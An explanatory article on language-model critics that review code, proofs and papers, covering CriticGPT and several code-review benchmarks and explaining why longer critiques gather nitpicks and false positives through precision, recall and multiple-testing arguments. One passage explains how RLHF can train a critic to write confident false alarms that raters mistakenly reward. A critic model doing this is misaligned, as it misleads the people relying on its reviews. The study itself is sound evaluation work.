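# Why longer model-written critiques collect nitpicks and false positives, and how critics are scored to prevent it

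## What a critic does and what counts as a bad objection

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, and writes down what is wrong with the answer. Another language model often writes the answer, which can be a program, a proof, a summary or a research paper. The critic's output, a critique, is a list of objections, each claiming one problem. A false positive is an objection to a problem that does not exist, and a nitpick is an objection that is true but too trivial to act on. "Spurious objection" covers both. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and reported that longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more spurious objections.

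The case for having models check other models is largely that AI produces work faster than people can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before it is merged. Pull requests rose to about 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

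More reviewers would not entirely solve this, because people miss problems even when they have time to find them. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each answer. Other contractors had planted bugs in the answers, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of them than the human critics did.

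Critiques can help people judge a model's answers. OpenAI built CriticGPT for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because their ratings feed back into training and better models make subtler mistakes, as *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains. Critiques can also train another model directly. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a reviewer model comments on every step a customer-service agent takes, and for each misstep it states what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. Critics also review code before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's code reviewer handles more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

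How much harm a bad objection does depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks while a model is in training, where catching errors matters most. For a reviewer that writes to working programmers, they put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every error, because people stop reading a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

### How a critic learns

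In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the earlier work behind CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown eight model-written critiques. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. On summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, the summaries' own writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so there was no noticeable drop in quality. But people had sorted through the model's suggestions first. The model had to produce a critique even of a perfect summary, and the team used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to trust the result.

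CriticGPT's makers replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that also shaped ChatGPT. It starts with a reward model: a language model with a modified output, so that it reads a text and returns one number for how good the text is. People supply the training data by comparing texts, which is easier than giving each one a consistent mark. In the standard version that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, training pushes the score of the preferred text above the score of the rejected one. If two critiques of the same program score a and b, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

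1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so a lead of two points stands for a chance of about 88%. Only the difference counts, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. For CriticGPT, contractors ranked several critiques of the same code, and the reward model learned to predict their overall rankings. The number it returns belongs to the critique as a whole. A critique with one excellent objection and two poor ones gets a single score, with no record of which objection earned it.

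In reinforcement learning, the critic writes a critique, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic's parameters to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the average score rises. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how strange the outputs can get as training raises the score. No step checks whether the critique is right about the code. If raters mistook confident false alarms for good catches, the reward model learns to score such alarms highly, which trains the critic to write them.

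### One critique, objection by objection

The appendix to the CriticGPT paper includes a critique short enough to go through in full. The programming task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked human programmers to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir".

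The function in ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its full form and raises an error unless the result starts with the characters "/safedir". If the path passes this check, the function opens the file for reading, and if that fails, it prints a message and returns nothing. CriticGPT attached three objections to lines of this code.

The first objection is to the check itself, and it is correct. The path "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open it. A symlink, a directory entry that points to a file elsewhere, also gets through because the code checks only the link's own path. Perry and colleagues' grading independently supports calling this a substantive fault, since they had counted solutions to the task as secure only if they blocked both symlinks and "..", the notation for moving up a directory. CriticGPT's suggested repair is only partial,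 because the Python function it names compares paths folder by folder, which blocks "/safedir_backup" but not symlinks.

The second objection is that the function opens files only for reading, when someone might need to write. This is true but a nitpick, because the task never mentions writing and read-only access is the cautious choice in a function meant to restrict access. The objection also includes a warning against opening files "without a specific mode". As a claim about this code, that part is a false positive, because the code specifies read mode, as noted in the objection's first sentence.

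The third is harder to classify. Its two points are that printing the text of an error can expose sensitive details, and that catching every kind of error without handling it properly can lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". Error messages do leak information in some settings, and a caller who expects a file may not be prepared to get nothing back. A reviewer might well insist on both points in a public web service, but they look like nitpicks in a short standalone function. Taken strictly, the claim about undefined behavior is wrong, since the function does the same definite thing each time. The "/safedir" check also comes before the error-catching block, so the block cannot suppress a refusal.

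CriticGPT's critique ends with a statement that all of these issues must be addressed, which gives a preference about file modes the same weight as an open security hole. McAleese and colleagues write in their caption that the critic catches a vulnerability and "overstates the severity of other issues". They do not call any of the issues invented, so labeling parts of the second and third objections false positives is a stricter reading than theirs. OpenAI's announcement shows the same example with only the first objection, which makes the critic look better.

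### Where the sorting is a judgment

People could reasonably classify that third objection differently, and other objections are also hard to classify. The contractors who rated critiques for McAleese and colleagues answered separate questions about whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and at least one "fake problem", on a scale from 1 to 7 with "I'm unsure" in the middle. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had named a particular known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks.

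The clearest definitions come from work on reviewing scientific papers. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls a review point sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. A false positive is roughly an unsound point, and a nitpick is roughly a sound point that isn't substantive. Three experts who scored the same 226 points using these definitions agreed only moderately. The average correlation between two experts' scores was 0.64 for soundness and 0.56 for severity, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ordering.

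Ryu and colleagues then used a language model to label about 23,000 points from reviews of machine-learning papers. The model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It labeled 27.1% of the points sound and substantive, 27.9% sound but not substantive, and 45.0% not sound, a group that includes points it was uncertain about. People had written 62.4% of the points and a model had written the rest. So even if none of the model-written points were both sound and substantive, more than half of the human-written ones would also have failed to be both.

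What counts as a bad objection also depends on the purpose of the work. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. Pointing it out is correct but may not be worth the reader's time.

### Precision and recall

A critic's list of objections can be judged by its precision, the share of the objections that are real, and its recall, the share of the real problems that it reports. Suppose a program has 4 real faults and a critic raises 6 objections, 3 of which identify different real faults. Its precision is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and its recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A critic that raised only its surest objection might reach 100% precision but only 25% recall, while one that objected to every line for every conceivable reason could reach full recall with precision close to zero.

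Users notice both kinds of failure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company about AI review comments. Of the respondents, 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, 42% said they nitpicked that often, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often.

Precision depends on which objections count as "real." Suppose the three bad objections in the example are one nitpick and two false positives. Researchers who require only that an objection be true would count the nitpick, giving 4 good objections out of 6 and a precision of 67%. Ryu and colleagues require an objection to be both sound and substantive, so they would report 50% for the same list.

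Studies also differ in how they decide whether an objection is good. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores a critique by counting the points that match reference critiques written by people, so a critic loses precision when it finds a real fault that those people missed. Ryu and colleagues avoid this by judging each point on its merits and using a reference list only for recall. Recall always requires such a list, and nobody has a complete one for real code. This is one reason McAleese and colleagues planted bugs, and why they describe precision and recall as an analogy for their ratings rather than exact measurements.

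### What "longer" means

A critique can be long because it uses many words or because it raises many objections. Where the CriticGPT training data contains both model-written and human critiques, the model-written ones average about 310 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the human ones about 126. Objections are easy to count in CriticGPT's format because each one is attached to a highlight, a passage quoted from the answer. The standard version of CriticGPT produces four highlights on average. Wordiness and the number of objections often rise together, but they are different complaints. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues, 53% met overly verbose or complex AI comments at least half the time, and 39% met too many comments.

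The reader may never see the reasoning a model does before it writes a critique. More of this reasoning does not necessarily lead to more objections, and it can lead to fewer. When Trębacz and colleagues varied how much their code reviewer could reason, they found that additional reasoning mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Their test used issues that people had already confirmed, so it cannot show whether any new findings from longer reasoning would be correct.

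The risk of spurious objections depends mostly on how many objections a critique makes. One objection spread over two hundred words is tiresome but leaves only one claim to check, while ten objections of twenty words each take up the same space and give the critic ten chances to be wrong.

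## What measurements show about length and spurious objections

The first evidence that longer critiques contain more spurious objections came from contractors' ratings in 2024. McAleese and colleagues showed each contractor four critiques of the same code together, without revealing whether a person or a model had written each one. The contractor scored every critique from 1 to 7 on six questions: whether it pointed out a particular known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problems, whether it contained at least one nitpick, whether it contained at least one fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others. The researchers compared scores within each group of four because people rate more consistently when they see the alternatives together.

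Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and fake problems. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. The paper gives no figure for how much risk each additional claim adds. The rating form was poorly suited to producing one because it measured whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, not what share of its objections were fake. A critique with one fake problem among ten objections would count the same as a critique with nine.

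Human critiques had by far the fewest nitpicks and fake problems, and ChatGPT's had the most. CriticGPT's had far fewer than ChatGPT's, though McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Some contractors started from a critique drafted by CriticGPT, often deleting comments but less often adding any. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer spurious objections, though still more than those of people working alone.

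This ordering does not isolate the effect of length, because the people also wrote less. Model-written critiques in the training data are on average more than twice as long as human ones, and the longest 5% exceed 704 tokens, compared with 284 for human critiques. Part of that gap is probably because most of the training data came from contractors who described a bug they had just planted, and someone who already knows the bug has little reason to write about anything else. But contractors who reviewed code without knowing the bugs also made fewer comments than the models did. McAleese and colleagues give these shorter reviews as their first reason why people caught fewer bugs. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT is also hard to separate from length, because reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT more concise.

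The raters also disagreed about most things other than whether a critique had named the known bug. When two raters compared the same pair of critiques for overall quality, they often preferred different ones. They agreed more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of it than when they rated critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, which had no carefully written bug description. So the evidence that longer critiques catch more bugs is more reliable than the evidence that they contain more nitpicks.

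### Asking a critic to look again

Newer benchmarks label each objection separately, so researchers can measure precision directly. To build *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, each with the code change that fixed the bug. They traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them, and used a language model to discard bugs that a careful reviewer could not have caught. Their hand-checked set has 174 pull requests with one known bug each.

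GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini reviewed each of these changes in two ways. In the one-pass version, the model read the change and listed its objections, with instructions to be concise and ignore style. In the loop version, the model then got its review back with a message that it had likely missed important bugs. The prompt made finding those bugs the main goal, allowed the model to remove only obvious false positives, and included the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the issue."

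Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise, meaning the comment was wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Style suggestions can count as valid, so some comments that a busy programmer would call nitpicks are not counted as noise.

The loop found more of the known bugs, but a larger share of its comments were noise. For GPT-5.2, recall rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, while the ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.11 to 1.95. For GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6% and the ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so more than half of its comments were noise.

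Whether precision fell in the loop depends on how it is defined. If only hits on the known bug count as correct, GPT-5.2's precision rose from 3.6% to 5.1%. If valid suggestions count too, it fell from 83.6% to 66.1%, a measure Pereira and colleagues call the usefulness rate. Under the narrower definition, a correct report of any other fault counts as an error. With one known bug per pull request, a reviewer that made five true and important comments would score at most 20% if only one was about that bug.

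The published percentages also allow a rough count of the comments. If each bug that GPT-5.2 found corresponds to one hit, the model wrote about 1,320 comments in one pass and 1,118 in the loop, while noise rose from about 216 comments to 379. The reviews would then have contained more noise despite being shorter, which would suggest that the pressure to find missed bugs caused the increase. GPT-5-mini fits the usual pattern better. Its total rose from about 912 comments to 1,505, and nearly all of the increase was noise, because useful comments rose only from about 677 to 718.

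### The same test eight months later

In November 2026 the same team published a new version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), and got the opposite result. They ran the one-pass and loop versions with four models, adding Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, and had three different models judge every comment. The loop found more of the known bugs and had a higher usefulness rate for all four models, whichever judge did the scoring.

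Averaged over the judges, GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 28.9% to 33.0% and its usefulness rate from 86.2% to 89.8%. The weakest model, GPT-OSS 20B, rose from 7.1% to 13.4% on detection and from 53.3% to 61.2% on usefulness. Across the twelve combinations of four models and three judges, the gain in detection was statistically significant in eight and the gain in usefulness in seven.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both versions, so its scores give the closest comparison.

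| Model and method | Known bugs found, March | Known bugs found, November | Usefulness rate, March | Usefulness rate, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 26.4% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, loop | 32.8% | 32.2% | 66.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 21.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, loop | 27.6% | 28.2% | 47.7% | 78.5% |

The usefulness of the loop's comments rose by 23 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 points for GPT-5-mini, while almost everything else stayed the same.

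One possible cause is the judge's instructions. The November prompt tells the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to call them valid. A more forgiving prompt should raise usefulness rates for both the single pass and the loop, though it could raise only the loop's if the loop produced many more borderline comments. But Pereira and colleagues also had the judges score GPT-5.2's comments with a stricter prompt that lacks the forgiving instruction. With Claude as judge, the usefulness rate fell to 38.2% for one pass and 50.7% for the loop. The loop still came out ahead, so the softer wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

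The loop's own prompt may have changed too. The November version lists kinds of failure to look for, such as invalid assumptions and problems that arise between changed lines, and includes an instruction not to repeat issues from the previous review. The March paper prints that part of the prompt incompletely, so these instructions may not be new. Both versions put the same pressure on the model to report more, including an instruction to keep doubtful issues.

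The reviews may also differ. In November, GPT-5.2's loop produced about 1,600 comments, or roughly nine per pull request, compared with the 1,118 that the March percentages imply. Either the team generated new reviews, or the March precision figures counted several comments about one bug as several hits. In the second case, the March totals are too low, and GPT-5.2's loop may not have written shorter reviews.

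The bug categories also shifted slightly, which suggests that the team regenerated some of the benchmark's labels. New descriptions of the known bugs could change which comments count as hits but should have little effect on which count as noise. These differences overlap, and the published results do not show which of them reversed the finding. Scoring the March comments with the November prompt would separate the judge's effect from the reviewer's.

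The November results cover more models and more judges, so they are still the stronger evidence on whether a second look necessarily makes a review noisier. They are much weaker evidence on how much noise there is, because the usefulness rate of the same one-pass comments from GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.4%, under a prompt meant to be lenient, to 99.1%, depending on the judge model and its prompt.

The human labels are inconclusive. Three experts labeled 60 comments, and each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude matched the majority label on 72% of the comments. All 60 came from GPT-5.2's loop, so the experts never compared them with the one-pass comments.

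### More comments from different models and tools

Several other benchmarks report the number of comments alongside precision. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Half of the pull requests had needed substantive changes after human review, and half had needed none. A language model checked each comment from an AI reviewer against the changes the pull request had needed. Comments that matched none of those changes counted as false positives, as did all comments on pull requests that had needed no changes.

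Precision is low as a result. When Zeng and colleagues compared review tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro running in a tool called PR-Review got the best overall score, but its precision was only 16.7%. On the pull requests that did need changes, its precision was between about 30% and 44%, depending on how many changes they needed.

Zeng and colleagues ran 16 models in PR-Review. GPT-5 wrote the most comments, 2.32 per pull request, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the fewest, 0.78. GPT-5's recall was far higher (35.9% compared with 13.9%), and its precision was only a little lower (14.7% compared with 16.9%). GPT-5 still produced about three times as many false positives, roughly 2 per pull request compared with 0.65.

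But this compares different models. GPT-5 may be the better reviewer, and its skill could hide a loss of precision that a longer list would cause in any one model.

Comparing tools that run the same model removes that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1.32 comments per pull request in PR-Review and 6.64 in Hybrid-Review, which also gives the model warnings from automatic rule checkers. Its precision fell from 16.7% to 2.8%, and its recall fell from 23.2% to 20.4%. With the same switch, DeepSeek-R1's recall rose from 25.5% to 28.4%, but it wrote nearly five times as many comments. The extra comments probably came largely from the checkers' warnings, so the result shows the harm from one poor source of objections more than the harm from length in general.

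In this benchmark, "false positive" also covers comments with faults other than being wrong, such as vagueness. When Zeng and colleagues read 100 of PR-Review's false positives about how code behaves, they attributed 48 to ignoring the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, although the same change had built the variable in a form that made unpacking safe. Another 17 treated a large change as risky because of its size, 13 came from not knowing a project's conventions, and 16 were too vague to act on.

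### How many false positives are real faults

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, measured how many real faults are missing from lists of only the issues human reviewers noticed. They started with 391 issues that reviewers had raised on 200 pull requests. They then had six models review the same code and asked 80 software engineers to check 2,145 of the models' comments. This added 1,114 valid issues, nearly three times the original number.

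A longer critique has more chances to include real faults that nobody had recorded, and each of these lowers its measured precision. SWR-Bench's low precision figures probably understate how precise its reviewers are for this reason, although Zeng and colleagues removed pull requests in which later fixes revealed a missed fault.

Zhang and colleagues used their fuller list to test five models in several set-ups. In one, the model received only the changed code with the pull request's title and description. In another, it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could search the whole project for context. Every model made far fewer comments in the agent set-up. The table shows the number of comments per patch for three of the five models. A pull request contains many patches.

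| Model | Set-up | Comments per patch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Agent | 0.09 | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Changed code only | 1.72 | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent | 0.11 | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Changed code only | 2.35 | 7.0% | 47.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | Agent | 0.14 | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Changed code only | 0.86 | 11.3% | 27.6% |

All five models were more precise when they wrote fewer comments, but by very different amounts. Writing less improves precision only if the critic can separate its good objections from its bad ones. Claude's precision more than quadrupled. GPT-5.2 cut its comments by a larger factor than Claude did but gained only three percentage points. GLM-4.7 wrote about a sixth as many comments and was hardly more precise, so its shorter list mostly meant missing more real faults.

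All five tested models had also helped to write the candidate comments, so the reference list probably favors the kinds of faults they notice. The agent set-up can also produce long reviews. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 4.6 Opus in Claude Code on the same 200 pull requests and got 5,980 comments, with a precision of 7.2%.

### Changing length within one model

None of these three designs varies only how much the model writes. The agent set-up also changes what the model can read, and Hybrid-Review also changes the input. The loop in CR-Bench keeps the model and the code the same but changes the request.

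Zeng and colleagues got longer reviews from one model with almost no loss of precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each pull request ten times, and a final call to the same model merged the ten reviews into one, with instructions to keep the valid points and drop the mistaken ones. Recall rose from 13.9% for a single review to 30.4% for the merged one. The published scores imply that precision stayed at about 17% while the number of comments per pull request rose from 0.78 to about 1.7, so the number of false positives per pull request also more than doubled.

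Merging repeated reviews helped because they found different things. Only 27 of the needed changes turned up in all five runs of one model. The merging step could also discard bad objections, so the result does not show what would happen if the model had to write a single review twice as long.

Two other studies vary or record length in words and look at what happens when another model uses the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) presents a method for training a model with written critiques of its answers, and compares critiques of different lengths. After training, the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests was 44.6 with critiques of seven tokens, 47.1 with critiques of about 683 tokens, and 46.0 with critiques of about 2,079 tokens, which were produced by a prompt asking for more detail. The paper attributes the small drop between the last two scores to the difficulty of extracting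 important information from a longer text. Invented objections could also have caused the drop, but the comparison does not count them.

In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic comments on a web page and another model revises it. With the study's own critic, the revised pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. With critics trained on other objectives, the relationship was weaker or irregular. The researchers did not control length, so they describe the pattern without claiming that longer critiques improve the page. Some pages may have had faults that were easy both to describe at length and to fix.

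The CriticGPT study comes closest to varying the number of objections while keeping the model and the task the same. Its search method has a setting that favors critiques with more highlights. Raising that setting made critiques more comprehensive but also increased their spurious claims.

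## Why a longer list contains more errors even if the critic is no worse

McAleese and colleagues call the link between length and nitpicks unsurprising, since a longer list of problems is more likely to include both a given bug and a nitpick. This explanation depends only on the length of the list, and simple probability shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose each of a critic's objections has the same probability p of being real, and that one objection being real has no bearing on the others. A list of n objections then contains n(1 − p) false ones on average. The chance that all n are real is p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one false objection is

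1 − p^n

If each objection independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that a list contains at least one wrong objection is 10% for one objection, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Precision stays at 90% throughout.

Raters judged whether each CriticGPT critique contained at least one nitpick or fake problem, so longer critiques would score worse even if their objections were just as good. Depending on the search setting, CriticGPT's critiques averaged between two and five highlights. If each highlight has a p = 0.9 chance of being a real problem, the chance of at least one false objection rises from 19% with two highlights to 41% with five. A yes-or-no score can even rank a more accurate critic below a less accurate one. Three objections that are each 80% likely to be real have a 49% chance of including a false one, while ten objections that are each 93% likely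 to be real have a 52% chance.

The merged reviews that Zeng and colleagues tested came close to this constant case, since precision barely changed as the number of comments grew.

### When later objections are weaker

Assuming that every objection on the list is equally likely to be real is generous, because a program has a limited number of real faults, and a critic that reports its surest findings first leaves the doubtful ones for the end. Suppose a critic makes ten objections whose probabilities of being real are, in order, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected number of real faults in a list of any length is the sum of the probabilities up to that point.

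| Objections listed | Expected real | Expected false | Expected precision | Chance of at least one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 88% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.65 | 1.35 | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 45% | nearly 100% |

The last five objections add 0.85 real finds and 4.15 false ones, so their precision is 17%, much lower than the 45% for the whole list. But the critic has not become worse at judging code, and recall is still rising.

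A critic can quickly stop finding new errors, even when many remain. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.5 check research-level proofs several times and pooled the objections from all the runs, so each run could add objections but not remove any. In 16 proofs where mathematicians had identified 24 errors, a single run of the standard method found 54% of the errors, with a precision of 76%. Further runs found hardly any of the remaining errors, so they added mostly repeats and objections that matched no known error.

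### Why nitpicks do not run out

A serious fault has to break something that matters to the task. In the "/safedir" function from the CriticGPT paper, the main requirement was to refuse files outside one directory, and there are a limited number of ways to fail at that. Nitpicks have no such limit, because someone might prefer almost any feature of a program to be different. A critic could correctly point out that the same short function hardcodes the directory's name, prints errors instead of logging them, and opens files without stating a text encoding, then go on to the variable names, the comments and the lack of tests. Fixing one of these gives the critic more to nitpick, since adding a logging system means choosing a format and level of detail.

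Other objections are just as easy to produce. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons language models gave for rejecting correct code. These include requirements the task never stated, extreme inputs it didn't mention, and slowness when it set no speed limit. Nearly every program leaves some inputs unspecified, and most could be faster. Such an objection is a false positive if the critic claims the code violates the task, and often a nitpick if the critic only suggests a change.

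How far precision falls along a list therefore depends on whether true but trivial remarks count as real.

### When there is nothing to find

If a piece of work has no faults, every fault a critic reports in it is false, however short the list. A critic's overall precision therefore depends on how much of the work it reviews is faulty, as well as on how good the critic is.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured this for tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Let d be the share of invented references that a tool flags, f the share of genuine references that it flags by mistake, and b the share of all references that are invented. Then

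precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the invented references and 5.0% of the genuine ones. In the test set, 54% of the references were invented, so about 92% of its flags were correct. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share for a conference. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 references would be invented, and Gemini would flag about 95 of them along with 490 genuine ones. Only 16% of its flags would be correct, and no other tool developed independently of the benchmark did better.

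A longer reference list gives the tool more chances to raise a false alarm. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each genuine reference, and its errors are independent, 92% of papers with 50 genuine references would get at least one false alarm.

The same thing happens in commercial products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Once the product worked well, real failures became so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them even at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 outputs contained two real failures, for example, a 1% rate would add about ten false alarms.

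Work that researchers label clean often has faults, though. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran AI reviewers on 30 recent papers to which they had added no errors. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. If the papers had been faultless, every flag would have been false. The researchers discarded vague or debatable remarks before judging the rest, so the result is weak evidence about nitpicks. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers examined 25 apparent false positives on answers that had avoided a planted false claim, and found that none were false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge model had caught some other error.

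How much of this applies depends on the critic. For *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) read 20 objections from each of several models to proofs that human graders had marked correct. Of GPT-5-mini's objections, 10 identified critical errors that the graders had missed, 6 were minor and 4 were nonsense. Of those from the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. If the graders' marks were assumed to be right, every objection from both models would count as a false positive.

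### Linked errors and misleading order

Objections are not independent. If a critic wrongly believes that a variable can be empty, it may report a crash in each of the five places where the program uses that variable. Linking errors like this does not change the average number of false objections, but it concentrates them in fewer critiques. Suppose ten objections all rest on one belief that has a 90% chance of being right. The chance of at least one false objection is then 10%, instead of the 65% it would be if the objections were independent, but when the belief is wrong, all ten are false.

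Huang and colleagues' results suggest that errors in separate checks are strongly linked. They ran up to seven checks on each proof, first on the whole proof and then on smaller parts, and rejected it if any check found a flaw. GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of correct proofs after one check and 85.0% after the full set. Seven checks with independent errors at the first check's rate would have accepted only about 55%. Part of the gap may come from short proofs getting fewer checks, and from checks of small parts having different error rates from checks of the whole.

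Errors cluster even more in *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case, correct or not, and they accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In one batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected everything.

The falling-precision example also depends on the critic putting its best objections first. If the ten objections in the example came in random order, expected precision would be 45% at every length, and the first three would include 1.35 valid objections on average instead of 2.65. If a critic lists objections in the order they appear in a file, stopping early saves the reader time but does not improve precision.

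Ordering issues well is a separate skill from finding them. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) compares fixed rules with a language model for ranking possible bugs in 13 software projects. The language model's ranking had higher precision at the top of the list. In two of the projects, it put a likely bug first where the rules did not. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) scores the order of flaws in a peer review separately from how many the review finds. A review that lists a minor flaw, a critical one, a minor one and a critical one, in that order, gets 0.86 out of 1 because both critical flaws should have come first.

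A shorter list can also have lower precision if the objections the critic drops are more often correct than the ones it keeps. Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. On the unaltered machine-learning papers, the long instructions cut its flags from 131 to 69 and its false flags from 12 to 9, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. The long instructions roughly halved the number of general comments, which were rarely wrong. Across the leading systems, 3% of general comments were false, compared with 67% of the objections to mathematics in the machine-learning papers.

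### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests with threshold α as 1 − (1 − α)^m, which is over 64% for 20 tests at 5%. This is the earlier formula with 1 − α in place of p. However, α is the chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, like the share of genuine references that a tool flags, and not the share of reported findings that are false.

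The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below the chosen level. It works even when errors are linked, because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. However, each test needs stronger evidence, so real effects are easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It controls the expected share of false findings among those reported, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. For a critic, this share is one minus precision. Bonferroni instead controls the chance of any fake problem at all, and CriticGPT's form included a question about whether there was one.

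*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bonferroni correction to a language-model critic of statistical models, which are mathematical descriptions of how a set of data came about. The critic reads a description of the data and the code for the statistical model. It writes short Python functions that each reduce a dataset to one number that might expose a weakness in the model. One function calculates how much more radon levels vary in basements than on first floors.

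To test a criticism, CriticAL uses the statistical model to simulate many datasets and runs the function on each of them and on the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose number is at least as large as the real one. If only 2 of 1,000 simulated datasets reach the real value, the p-value is 0.002, and the statistical model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect. In the main experiments, the critic proposed 24 functions for each statistical model. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 24, so 0.002 becomes 0.048, which falls just below a 5% threshold.

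Li and colleagues checked the error rates on artificial data, where they knew whether the statistical model was right. Some datasets came from the model under test. Others came from a different model, such as one that produces more extreme values than the bell curve under test. A false positive meant that at least one of the 24 tests flagged a correct model. The false-positive rate closely matched the chosen threshold, so running 24 tests produced no more false positives than a single test would. At any given false-positive rate, CriticAL also detected more of the wrong models than standard tests of the mean and variance did.

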